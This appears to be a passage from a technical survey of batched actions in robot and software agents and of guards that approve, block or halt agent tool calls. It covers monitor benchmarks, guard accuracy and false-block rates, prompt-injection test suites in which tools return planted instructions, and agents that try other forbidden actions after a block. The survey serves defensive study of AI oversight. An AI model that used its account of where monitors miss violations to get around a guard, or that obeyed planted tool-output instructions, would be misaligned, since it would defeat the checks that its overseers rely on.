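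Finally, changing one chunk can have a different effect from changing all of them. *Act on the Low Frequencies* (2026) tested a related shortcut, executing a coarse version of a chunk rebuilt from only the first two rows of its code. Doing this for a single chunk made little difference. Of 10,240 continuations from 40 restored situations, 386 failed, compared with 416 for the full version. When another policy used coarse chunks at every call, its success on LIBERO's long tasks fell. A test of one interruption therefore can't predict the effect of a monitor that triggers throughout a task, and a sweep over s can't predict the effect of one well-timed interruption.

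### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To credit an improvement to the timing of an interruption, an experiment has to keep several other things the same:

| Hold fixed | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| The starting state, the random seed and every action before the change | The robot meets the change in a different position |
| The trained policy and H | A different s may suit each version, and shorter chunks may be worse plans |
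| The number of policy calls | More looks pass for better-timed looks |
| Computing time, with the scene moving while the model computes | A monitor that needs five times the calls seems to cost nothing |
| Synchronous or asynchronous execution, the way chunks join, and the action rate | Pauses, jolts or speed decide the result |
| The time limit, counting the time an intervention uses | Extra time, or the lack of it, decides the result |

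Matching a monitor on both the number of calls and computing time may require two baselines. A fixed s with the same call rate can use less computing time, because running the monitor also takes computing time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues call for matching both observation and computing budgets.

The fixed baseline should use the best s for that policy and task, and developers should choose it using attempts outside the final test. A second baseline interrupts as often as the monitor but at random moments. If it does as well as the monitor, the monitor's alarms add nothing. Discarding the queue at the true moment of change, as in *CALVIN-MAX*, shows what the same response would achieve with perfect detection. Other methods can exceed that result, because a guided or corrected plan can do better than an ordinary re-plan.

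Evaluations should also report results separately for each kind of change and for undisturbed runs. Pakdamansavoji warns that re-planning often may protect against moved objects but lose the benefit of old plans when the image is bad. Averaging results over the two conditions would hide this tradeoff. Li, Han and colleagues recommend reporting the age of the observation behind each action, whether actions were available when the robot needed them, and how smoothly the chunks joined.

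None of the three studies measured safety. A robot that stops before hitting a hand and then fails its task counts as a failure in all of them, while one that finishes after a collision can count as a success. A comparison for an overseer meant to prevent harm also has to record contacts, forces and the time from the change to the first altered movement.

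## Batched actions in software agents

Acting without looking is often less of a problem for a software agent than for a robot, because a screen usually stays still while the agent works. However, the agent's mistakes can be harder to reverse, since it can't unsend an email the way a robot can reach again for a cube it missed.

### How an agent commits to several actions

An agent can issue a batch as parallel tool calls, as an ordered list of clicks and keystrokes, or as a program.

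With parallel tool calls, the model requests several operations in one turn, such as looking up flights on three dates, and receives all the results together. The calls may run at the same time, so none of them can use another's result. Parallel calls suit independent lookups, but they make actions with side effects hard to stop. If an agent sends five emails in parallel and one fails, the other four may already have been sent.

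An ordered list of actions is a software agent's closest counterpart to a robot's action chunk. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed agents that operate a desktop computer. If an agent sends a single request to click a field, type some text and press Enter, they count it as one batch of three actions. The computer carries them out in order, and the agent does not need a new screenshot until the end.

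An agent that writes a program commits to rules instead of a fixed list of actions. For example, a program that renames 400 files can skip any file whose new name is already taken and stop if the disk is full, without another model call.

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (MAI-UI Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes an agent playing a browser game in which a running dinosaur jumps over obstacles. The obstacles keep moving while the model processes a screenshot, so calling the model for every jump would have been too slow. Instead, the agent wrote a program that monitored the screen and pressed the jump key. An early version relied on obstacles being darker than the background, which stopped being true when the game switched from day to night, so the model had to study the new images and rewrite that rule. The final program made 50 jumps in 60 seconds. It could react much faster than the model,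 but only to situations its code covered.

### How a batch differs from a robot chunk

The first difference from a robot is that a software agent's environment often stays unchanged until the agent acts, as the half-filled booking form does. But applications take time to respond. In common test set-ups, 2.5 to 3.5 seconds pass between an action and the next screenshot, mostly because of a fixed two-second pause. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut this delay to under 30 milliseconds, the average task took longer, 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5. The agent was receiving screenshots before the application had reacted. In one case it opened a "Save As" dialog, received a screenshot without the dialog, and requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later. The same problem can occur within a batch if a click arrives before its target menu has opened.

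Software can also return exact results, such as the text now in a field or the number of files copied, while a robot has to estimate the equivalent from camera images. But a success message may only confirm that the input was sent. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Linux's accessibility service reports invoking an action, which does not establish that the intended change took place.

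The computer sometimes receives different input from what the model requested. Aggarwal and colleagues found that widely used tools typed ">" when the agent had asked for "<". One harness, the software that connects a model to the computer, ran only the first of several tool calls and silently discarded the rest. After an error like that, the model may plan its next batch of actions on a wrong assumption about what is on the screen. An overseer therefore needs a record of both what the model requested and what the computer did.

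Software agents can undo some actions easily and others not at all. An agent can restore a file exactly from a backup, whereas a robot can't restore a broken cup. But the agent can't take back a message that someone has read, or erase a payment by refunding it.

### When models choose to batch

Qwen-UI-Agent uses both screen actions and text commands. On two versions of OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on real desktop software, its batches contained 3.1 actions on average. It used at least one batch in 62% of tasks on the older version and 89% on the newer, harder one.

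The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives a batching rate of about 40% for its agent but describes this figure in two ways. With an average batch of 3.1 actions, 100 actions take about 73 model turns if 40% of individual actions belong to batches, or about 54 if 40% of turns are batches.

The agent tends to batch actions when it can predict the intermediate states, and it ends the batch when the next decision depends on a new screenshot, a command's output, a dialog or an error. In one example, it used 21 consecutive actions to fill in an email and stopped when the window for choosing an attachment opened.

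Models can learn to batch actions without being taught to directly. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning on automatically scored computer tasks. During training, its tool calls per turn rose from about one to between 1.4 and 1.9, and its attempts became 33–45% shorter with the same task performance. The researchers suggest that training favored attempts that finished before reaching each attempt's step limit.

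The trained model would issue "File", "Export" and "PDF" as one batch. Wang, Lu and colleagues report that actions with unpredictable results, such as those that depend on a network response or a dialog the agent has to read, were "conspicuously absent" from its batches. They base this on recorded attempts they inspected and give no count.

That caution may not carry over fully to real websites. Most of the training environments were imitation web applications, which leave out network delays, rate limits and rare server failures. The scoring also checked only the final state, so training did little to discourage destructive batches that end in the same state as a clean edit, such as deleting a document and then recreating it.

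Models also differ in how often they batch actions. With the interface from *Hybrid Computer Use*, 58% of Claude Opus 5.5's calls that performed desktop actions contained at least two such actions, compared with 11–21% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7.

### What batching gains and costs

The clearest test of batching comes from Aggarwal and colleagues. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 OSWorld tasks, once as usual and once with a rule that it had to take a new screenshot after every action. They also compared two settings for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, at three levels of reasoning effort:

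| Model and effort | Setting | Score | Time per task | Actions per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | One action per screenshot | 91.62% | 183 s | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | Batched | 91.62% | 127 s | 2.8 |
| Kimi K3, low | Single tool | 71.62% | 177 s | 6.8 |
| Kimi K3, low | Batched tools | 73.62% | 150 s | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3, high | Single tool | 81.62% | 305 s | 12.7 |
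| Kimi K3, high | Batched tools | 79.62% | 358 s | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | Single tool | 85.62% | 606 s | 5.0 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | Batched tools | 89.62% | 444 s | 4.6 |

For Astra, batching reduced the time by 31% without changing the score. It needed 7.1 batches per task instead of 16.5 separate actions, and saved about 6 seconds for each screenshot-and-reply cycle it avoided. It also took more actions in total, 19.9 per task compared with 16.5. The counts don't show whether the extra actions were harmless keystrokes or mistakes that the agent then had to correct.

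Batching may still carry risks despite the equal scores. With 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points, and Astra's scores at low effort had a standard deviation of 1.8 points over five repeated runs, so a small loss of accuracy could easily go unnoticed. The benchmark also measures only whether the agent completed the task, not what it did to other files or accounts along the way.

The Kimi K3 results provide little evidence about the effect of batch size. The "single tool" setting still allowed many actions inside one block of code, and its batches were larger than those in the "batched tools" setting at every level of effort. At maximum effort, batched tools scored 4 points higher, a difference of only two tasks, and took 162 seconds less. At high effort, they were slower and scored one task lower.

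An agent can also be fast with little batching. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort averaged 1.2 actions per batch but matched Astra's score and its time of 127 seconds, at about a seventh of the cost.

The gain should be largest when the actions are independent, as in a long form. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, tested an agent from his company, FillApp, on a form with 28 fields. The results were:

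| Approach | Tool calls | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One field at a time | 38 | 245.1 s | 260,000 |
| Several fields per call | 10 | 104.5 s | 154,000 |

Calls fell by 74% but time fell by only 57%, because each batched call took longer. The comparison covers a single form and reports speed and cost, but not how many fields the agent filled in correctly.

### How far a mistake can run

Suppose one action in a batch of ten goes wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten. The number of actions that follow it ranges from nine, if the first action fails, to zero, if the last one does, and averages (9 + 8 + … + 0)/10 = 4.5. For a batch of n actions, the average is (n − 1)/2.

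Checks reduce this number, but by how much depends on the faults they miss:

| Arrangement | Average further actions after the fault |
|---|---|
| One batch of ten, no check inside | 4.5 |
| Two batches of five, with the fault always noticed between them | 2 |
| A check after every action that can never detect 20% of faults | 0.9 |
| A check after every action that misses a fault 20% of the time, independently at each check | 0.2 |

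The last two checks both catch 80% of faults at the first opportunity, but they differ in how likely they are to catch the rest later. A check that accepts a wrong date as valid will still accept it nine actions later, whereas a check that missed a fault only because the page was loading slowly will probably catch it next time.

The average batch size can understate how many actions follow a fault. Suppose an agent issues two single actions and one batch of seven. The mean batch size is three, which suggests that one more action would follow a random fault on average. But seven of the nine actions are in the long batch, where most faults would therefore occur, so the true average is 2.3. Qwen-UI-Agent's mean batch size is 3.1, but a random fault in its 21-action email batch would be followed by ten more actions on average.

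The number of further actions also matters less than what they do. If the tenth action is "Send", nine out of ten faults come before it, and in each case an unchecked batch sends the flawed message. Ending the batch just before "Send" lets the model look first. At the rate measured for Astra, this adds about 6 seconds. An approval rule could require the same pause for every message.

### Halting at the first failed action

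An interface can stop a batch partway through without another model call. Hybrid Computer Use, from Microsoft Research, does this with accessibility data, the names and states of buttons and fields that applications provide for screen readers. It works as follows:

1. The agent reads a list of the controls in a window, each with a reference such as "r12".
2. It sends up to 64 ordered steps. Each step is an action or a wait.
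3. Before each action, the interface finds the control in the live window and confirms that it is the same one and can accept the action. If another control has replaced it, the interface doesn't pick a similar one instead.
4. A wait step sends no input. It holds until an expected state appears, such as an open dialog or a ticked box, and fails if the time runs out.
5. The first failed step ends the batch. The interface reports how many steps it completed and what changed.

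In the flight-booking example from the first section, the agent typed a date, and a calendar stayed open over the tick box. If the agent had added a step that waits for the calendar to close, the wait would have timed out and stopped the batch before the box was ticked or the flight was paid for. But this only works if the agent thinks to add that step.

Before a click at screen coordinates, the interface compares the current arrangement of windows with the one in the last screenshot. If a new window has appeared, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. This check would probably miss a calendar drawn inside a web page, because the calendar is not a separate window.

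Vardanyan's agent uses version numbers to protect against outdated references. A "Cancel" button might be number 10 in one snapshot of a page, and a "Delete" button number 10 in the next. The agent therefore has to include the snapshot number, writing "1:10" for button 10 in snapshot 1. If the current snapshot is now 2, the action fails instead of clicking "Delete".

After a halt, the agent has to determine whether the failed step had any effect. The interface in *Hybrid Computer Use* distinguishes input that certainly never reached the application from input that may have. If a click on "Pay" certainly never arrived, the agent can try again. If the click's effect is unknown, clicking again could submit a second payment, so the agent should first look for a confirmation.

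Halting catches only the errors that the checks detect. If the agent types the wrong passenger's name into the right field, every step succeeds and the batch doesn't halt. Across four models, Hybrid Computer Use scored 2.9 to 12.9 points higher on OSWorld than another desktop interface, CUA Driver. The two interfaces also differ in how they present the screen and report changes, so the result doesn't show how much halting contributed.

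Halting a batch also leaves the effects of its earlier steps in place. If a batch withdraws money from one account and fails before depositing it in another, even a prompt halt leaves the money in neither account.

### Validating the whole batch first

In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), each agent manages one person's private calendar and negotiates meetings with other agents by message. To book a meeting, an agent submits a batch of actions that moves conflicting appointments and then adds the meeting. The environment checks the batch against the agent's calendar and applies all of it if it is valid, or none of it otherwise. Databases have long used the same rule for transactions to avoid half-finished changes.

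Suppose an agent submits a batch that moves a dentist's appointment from 10:00 to 14:00 and adds a meeting at 10:00, but 14:00 is taken. If the environment applied each action separately and ignored failures, the meeting could overlap the dentist's appointment. With all-or-nothing validation, the calendar stays unchanged, and the agent can submit a corrected batch if it has retries left.

The check uses only information available to the environment, so it can accept batches that are each valid for the agent's own calendar even when the agents have chosen different times. The environment therefore compares the calendars afterwards and marks the meeting as unresolved if they don't match. Even with validation, the seven models tested by Zou and colleagues successfully scheduled only 77–93% of their meetings. The researchers did not run a version that applied batches partially, so the benchmark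 doesn't measure how much the rule helps.

All-or-nothing validation suits a calendar because a program can work out the result of every action in advance. The agent filling in the flight form can't do this because it can't tell from its list of clicks whether the form's calendar will stay open. Validation also rejects valid actions along with invalid ones. If the seventh of ten independent actions is invalid, the first six have to wait for the next attempt.

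### Trying the batch on a copy

When nobody can predict the result of an action, a system can first run the proposed actions in a copy of the current state, such as a duplicate folder or a saved virtual machine. A verifier checks the result after each action. If the seventh of ten fails, the system commits the first six to the real environment, discards the other four, and prompts the model to continue from there. A³ accepts part of a robot chunk in a similar way, but it relies on the policy's own predictions because it can't copy the physical environment.

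If the batch runs first on a copy of the flight form, the fifth action changes the date there instead of ticking the box. A verifier that compares the date with the customer's request catches the error, and the system commits only the first four actions to the real form. The model then sees that form with the calendar open. In the ten-action example, a verifier that catches every fault prevents the faulty action and the average of 4.5 actions that would have followed it, whereas halting usually happens after the faulty action has taken effect.

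This only works where copying is possible. The mock applications in *CUA-GYM* let a program set, inspect and reset everything in a session, and they keep each session's changes separate. Wang, Lu and colleagues built them partly because real websites do not allow such control. An airline will not provide a private copy of its booking system, so a trial run would have to simulate the airline's replies or stop before the first action that reaches the airline. A payment made in a copy is harmless only if the copy is not connected to the bank.

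The real environment can also change during the trial. Suppose the copy shows one seat left and the agent books it there, but another customer buys the real seat before the system commits. Replaying the clicks could then select a different seat or fail halfway. Similarly, replacing a folder with its copy could erase edits a colleague made during the trial. The system therefore has to check that the relevant parts of the real state still match what it copied before it commits anything, and start again if they don't.

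## Approving and blocking tool calls inside a batch

A batch can run as planned and still do something it shouldn't, such as paying the wrong person. Halting at the first failed step doesn't prevent that, so a guard or a person has to judge the actions. They can judge each call separately, the whole batch before it starts, or the complete run afterwards.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

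- It must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient must stay under a daily cap.
- Once the user revokes access, it must send nothing more.

### One call, the whole batch or the finished run

Suppose the cap is $1,000 and the assistant issues a batch of three $400 transfers to the same recipient. A guard that checks each transfer in isolation approves all three. A guard that keeps a running total allows the first two and blocks the third. A guard that checks the whole batch can calculate the $1,200 total and reject all three transfers before any money moves. A review after the run finds the excess only once the recipient has the money.

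A running total can still fail if the transfers run in parallel. If the guard checks all three before any has gone through, each check may find that nothing has been spent yet. The guard therefore has to count the money as spent when it approves a transfer, not when the bank confirms it.

How often a guard decides and how much it reads are separate choices. *ToolSafe* (2026) defines a check that judges a single call but also takes as input the user's request, all earlier calls with their results, and the tool's description. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives up to 20 earlier steps. A guard that approves a batch of ten calls up front judges the tenth without the results of the first nine, which it would have if the calls ran in order and it checked each one just before it ran.

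A plan can be even less specific than a list of calls. In *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026), the model writes a plan before any concrete values exist, and the plan specifies only which earlier result each value will come from. A payments plan might be "read the invoice, then pay the amount on it to the account on it". A guard can determine from this plan that it ends in a payment, but not whether the invoice is for $90 or $90,000. KAIJU fills in a call's values and checks its authorization when the call is ready to run.

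Some failures are omissions. *AgentDoG2* (2026) includes agents that never revoke temporary access after using it. Every call in such a run may be acceptable, and the agent could still revoke the access at any point before the run ends. *AgentDoG2* says that inspecting isolated actions is not enough for long tasks, and it offers separate guards for single steps and complete runs. Its 1,000 test runs average 49 tool calls.

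| Unit of checking | Information available | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each call, just before it runs | Exact arguments, plus earlier results if the guard keeps a history | What the agent will do next, and without a history, harm built from harmless steps | One check per call, and more chances of a false block |
| Batch or program, before it starts | All the planned steps and how they combine | Results that do not exist yet | One longer check |
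| Finished run | Everything on record, including duties left undone | The chance to prevent harm | One long check, with no delay for the agent |

### Refusing one call in a batch

If a guard refuses one call in a batch, the system needs a rule for the others. *Agentao* (2026), a program that runs agents' tool calls, can execute the calls that pass its permission checks as a batch and report each refusal to the model as an explicit result. That suits independent lookups, but some calls depend on each other. If one call pays an invoice and the next marks it as paid, refusing only the payment leaves the accounts showing a payment that never happened. The system has to approve or refuse such calls together, or make the second wait for the first to succeed.

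Systems also differ in what the agent may do after a block. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, a block ends the run. *OSGuard* (2026) gives the agent the reason for the block, and the agent then proposes a different action from the same state. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) allow a limited number of retries, then block the call permanently and alert a person, who receives the full history.

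When a person approves a call, the system should execute exactly that call. *Policy as Code* (2026) stores the pending action with all its details and resumes it on the user's next turn. The model doesn't have to write the call again, so it can't change a detail, such as the amount, by mistake.

### What it costs to check every call

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter guard to judge both single calls and finished runs. The training data include runs that are identical up to a risky step. At that step, one run takes the unsafe action and the others refuse it or find a safe alternative, so the guard has to judge the action and can't rely on the situation alone.

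The guard was tested on three benchmarks with the same agent. In AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the agent's tools return text with planted instructions, and an attack succeeds if the agent carries them out. AgentHarm measures how far the agent complies with harmful requests and how often it completes harmless ones.

| Benchmark | Harm without guard | Harm with StepGuard | Useful work without guard | Useful work with StepGuard |
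|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 (score) | 3.4 (score) | 70.9% | 52.8% |

On AgentDojo, each check took 0.6 seconds. At 4.22 calls per task, checking added 2.5 seconds, or about 7% of the total task time. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests on screen actions, batching saved about 6 seconds for every model turn it avoided. If the saving is similar for tool calls, an agent can have every call in a batch checked and still keep most of the time saved by batching.

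Blocking harmless tool calls can prevent an agent from completing its task, as well as delay it. StepGuard caused little or no drop in the completion rate on AgentDojo, but a drop of 18 percentage points on AgentHarm. Even rare false blocks add up over a run of many calls, as a robot monitor's false alarms do.

A guard trained on one unit, such as a finished run, may do badly on another, such as a single call. Zheng, Li and colleagues compared a version of the guard from *AgentDoG* (2026), an earlier project from the AgentDoG2 team, with a general model of the same size and family. The guard was more accurate than the general model on finished runs (74.1% against 70.5%) but much less accurate on single calls (52.5% against 79.3%). In their analysis of its errors, the guard approved only 26.5% of safe examples, so using it before each call would block most of an agent's legitimate work.

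None of these studies tests the same guard on the same tasks while changing how much it checks at once. Zheng, Li and colleagues report 83.0% accuracy for StepGuard on finished runs and 84.8% on single calls, but the two figures come from different benchmarks. *AgentDoG* judged some runs turn by turn, counting a run as unsafe if any turn was, because one guard, ShieldGemma, could not fit whole runs into its input. There is therefore no whole-run result to compare. It is still unknown how much safety or useful work a developer would gain by moving the same guard from single calls to whole batches.

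### Harm built from harmless steps

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to that workspace. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. Their guard decides before every call but carries a summary of the whole run from one call to the next. For each proposed call:

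1. It updates the summary and predicts the state after the call.
2. It computes one score for immediate danger and another for risk building up over the run. The second score's training target is highest just before a harmful step and fades with distance from it.
3. It takes two averages of the build-up score, one over the latest few calls and one over the whole run, with older calls counting for less.
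4. It combines the danger score and both averages into a total risk.
5. It blocks the call if the danger score alone is high enough, holds it if the total risk is, and otherwise lets it run.

Leaving out the weights, the total risk is

S = 1 − (1 − danger) · (1 − long average) · (1 − recent average).

If the values for the public link are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, then S = 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.79. This is above a threshold of 0.7, so the guard holds the call, even though each value alone is below it. The thresholds come from a set of safe runs, using the highest score in each run, as in conformal calibration for robot monitors.

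On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of gradually increasing risk, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and flagged 3.7% of safe ones. These percentages match 26 and 1 out of 27, so the test was probably small. DreamGuard had been trained on other SafetyDrift runs. On three benchmarks it had not been trained on, it caught 74–77% of unsafe runs and flagged between 9.8% and 29.4% of safe ones. Each check took 25 milliseconds on average, far less than StepGuard's, though the two studies timed their checks on different tasks.

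On one of the new benchmarks, the guard's memory helped mainly by reducing false alarms on harmless calls that looked suspicious. A version without the running summary caught every unsafe run but also flagged 73.7% of safe runs, compared with 9.8% for the full guard. A version without the build-up score flagged 24.9% of safe runs.

### Whether and when to step in

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the harmful action. Lin and colleagues count earlier intervention as better, but an intervention made before any sign of danger has no evidence to support it.

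*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits both how early and how late a monitor should interrupt. Each of its 1,139 runs is marked with the first sign of danger and the step at which harm would become irreversible. In one run, the first sign is a warning that some files carry a "critical asset" tag, and the harmful step is a command to delete them in bulk without confirmation. The monitor reads the run turn by turn and has to decide whether and when to interrupt, and what the risk is. A perfect interruption comes between the two marks and names the right type of risk.

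GPT-4o did best of 16 models, interrupting perfectly in 40.7% of runs, too early in 31.1% and too late in 0.7%. In the other 27.5%, it named the wrong risk or possibly never interrupted. Across all models, 46.6% of interruptions were too early and 0.4% too late. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may have better timing. GPT-4o's lead is also uncertain because the researchers used GPT-4o to place the marks, though a second model and human reviewers checked them.

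Premature interruptions were often reactions to particular words. According to Sun and colleagues, smaller models tended to stop the agent as soon as words such as "payment" or "transfer" appeared, even when the operation was harmless. When the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from interrupting too early to interrupting at the right time in 115 runs, compared with 25 to 27 for the smaller open models they tested.

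Every run in PASTABench leads to harm, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a monitor would interrupt a harmless run.

### Calls made from inside a program

When a model writes a program that calls tools, the guard can check the program, the calls it makes, or both. Products differ in which of these checks they allow.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* guide (August 2026 version) recommends direct calls by default for actions that change something or need approval, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". Developers set whether the model can call each tool directly, from a program, or both, and the default is direct calls only. For example, a payments assistant could use a program to read and total 50 invoices, then make each transfer as a separate direct call.

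In OpenAI's design, a program can pause until someone approves a call to a tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. For the developer's own tools, the program pauses while the developer's application carries out the call. OpenAI tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every such call and to require approval for high-impact actions, whatever makes the call.

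For direct calls, developers using OpenAI's agent toolkit can write a function that determines from the arguments whether each call needs approval, according to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide. Transfers under $50, for example, could go through without a prompt. A person can also approve some of the waiting calls and leave the rest pending, according to OpenAI's *human in the loop* page. This is convenient for unrelated payments, but it can leave the work half done when calls depend on each other.

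In Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, a program also pauses at each call to a developer's tool and hands the call to the developer's application, so the application can run a guard or ask a person before it returns a result. But if the result takes longer than about four minutes, the call fails with a timeout error, and the model typically tries again. A person who responds late could then find two requests for the same transfer and approve both. Giving each payment an identifier that the bank accepts only once would prevent a double payment. Anthropic says the feature is a weak fit for tools that need immediate user feedback between calls.

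The results of these inner calls go to the program, and the model receives only the program's final output. The model can't notice a strange payee on an invoice unless the program reports it, so a guard has to read the intermediate results itself. Computer and browser actions don't have this problem, because a program can't call Anthropic's tools for them. When the model issues several of these actions in one turn, the application runs them in order as a batch, according to Anthropic's *Tool reference*. The developer can therefore put a check between any two actions.

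In Docker's *Code Mode*, the model writes a script of tool calls and the user gets one approval prompt for the whole script. The individual calls get no prompts or permission checks, and the script can make calls that the user's rules would otherwise block. Docker advises treating the approval as permission for everything the available tools can do. The user can watch each call as it happens and cancel the script partway.

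Under these rules, someone who approves a script that pays "all overdue invoices" approves the payments before anyone knows their number or size. A cap in the payment tool would still limit the damage, because it applies however the call is made.

### Which rules a guard can enforce

In computer security, as Ray recounts, Schneider showed in 2000 that the rules a monitor can enforce when it can only halt a program are safety properties. A safety property, in this sense, is a rule whose violation happens at a definite point and can't be repaired afterward. The daily cap is a safety property because the assistant breaks it at the moment a transfer pushes the total over $1,000.

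The rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because the confirmation may still come at any point, so a monitor can never detect a violation. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in 2005 that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress actions and insert them later. Such a monitor holds back the payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releases both.

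Ray analyses a guard that must allow, block or replace each action before it takes effect, when the effect may be irreversible. The guard must prevent every violation and never interfere with a run that obeys the rule. No guard can meet both requirements for the confirmation rule, because the confirmation may never come if it allows the payment, and blocking the payment disrupts an agent that would have confirmed.

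Ray proves that if all the guard's queries return correct answers, it can enforce exactly the safety properties it has enough memory to track. For the daily cap, it needs one counter for each recipient and day. Substituting actions doesn't let the guard enforce any additional rules, but it can make a refusal less disruptive. For example, with $800 already sent, the guard could replace a $400 transfer with one for $200.

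Batching can help with the confirmation rule. If the payment and the confirmation arrive in the same batch, the guard can check that it has both before releasing either. But the confirmation could still fail after the payment goes through, and it can't be prepared in advance if it has to include the payment's receipt number. A better rule may be "no second payment until the first is confirmed", which is a safety property that a guard can enforce by blocking the second payment.

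### When the guard makes mistakes

A program can add up transfers, but deciding whether an email contains personal data requires judgment, and a guard will sometimes get it wrong. Ray shows that, for a given amount of information and a given rate of missed violations, the rate of false blocks can't go below a certain minimum. Combining several judges that read the same text may get closer to this minimum but can't go below it. More information can lower the minimum and never raises it. This favors giving a per-call guard the history of the run, provided the model behind it can use a long history well.

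The chance of missing a violation also grows over a run. If a guard misses each violation independently with 5% probability, and an agent attempts ten violations in a run, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If only one call in ten is a violation on average, the chance over ten calls is about 5%. A developer who wanted to guarantee at most a 5% chance over ten calls by dividing that allowance equally would have to limit the miss rate to 0.5% per call. Calibrating the guard on complete runs avoids this division.

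Ray tried to calibrate 23 judges on the texts of 132 AgentDojo instructions, 35 of them violations. With the allowed miss rate set at 5%, every judge's threshold blocked everything because the test was too small. A 5% guarantee needs at least 19 violations for calibration, and Ray used half of the 35, which is at most 18. With the allowed miss rate at 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of harmless instructions. The judges read only the instructions, without the context that a guard would normally have.

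A guard also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with no guard and with each of two guards:

| Guard | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller guard was safer mainly because it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. The larger guard's effect on attacks could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 episodes run with and without each guard, 29 attacks succeeded only without the larger guard, and 22 succeeded only with it. For the smaller guard, 34 succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a guard to the agent acting differently after a block.

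Recordings of runs without a guard can't show how a policy responds to a blocked call. Suppose two payments assistants behave identically without a guard, and each attempts a forbidden transfer. When a guard blocks the transfer, one assistant stops, while the other tries a different forbidden transfer. The guard would get the same detection score on recordings of both, but it would have to intervene again to keep the second one safe.
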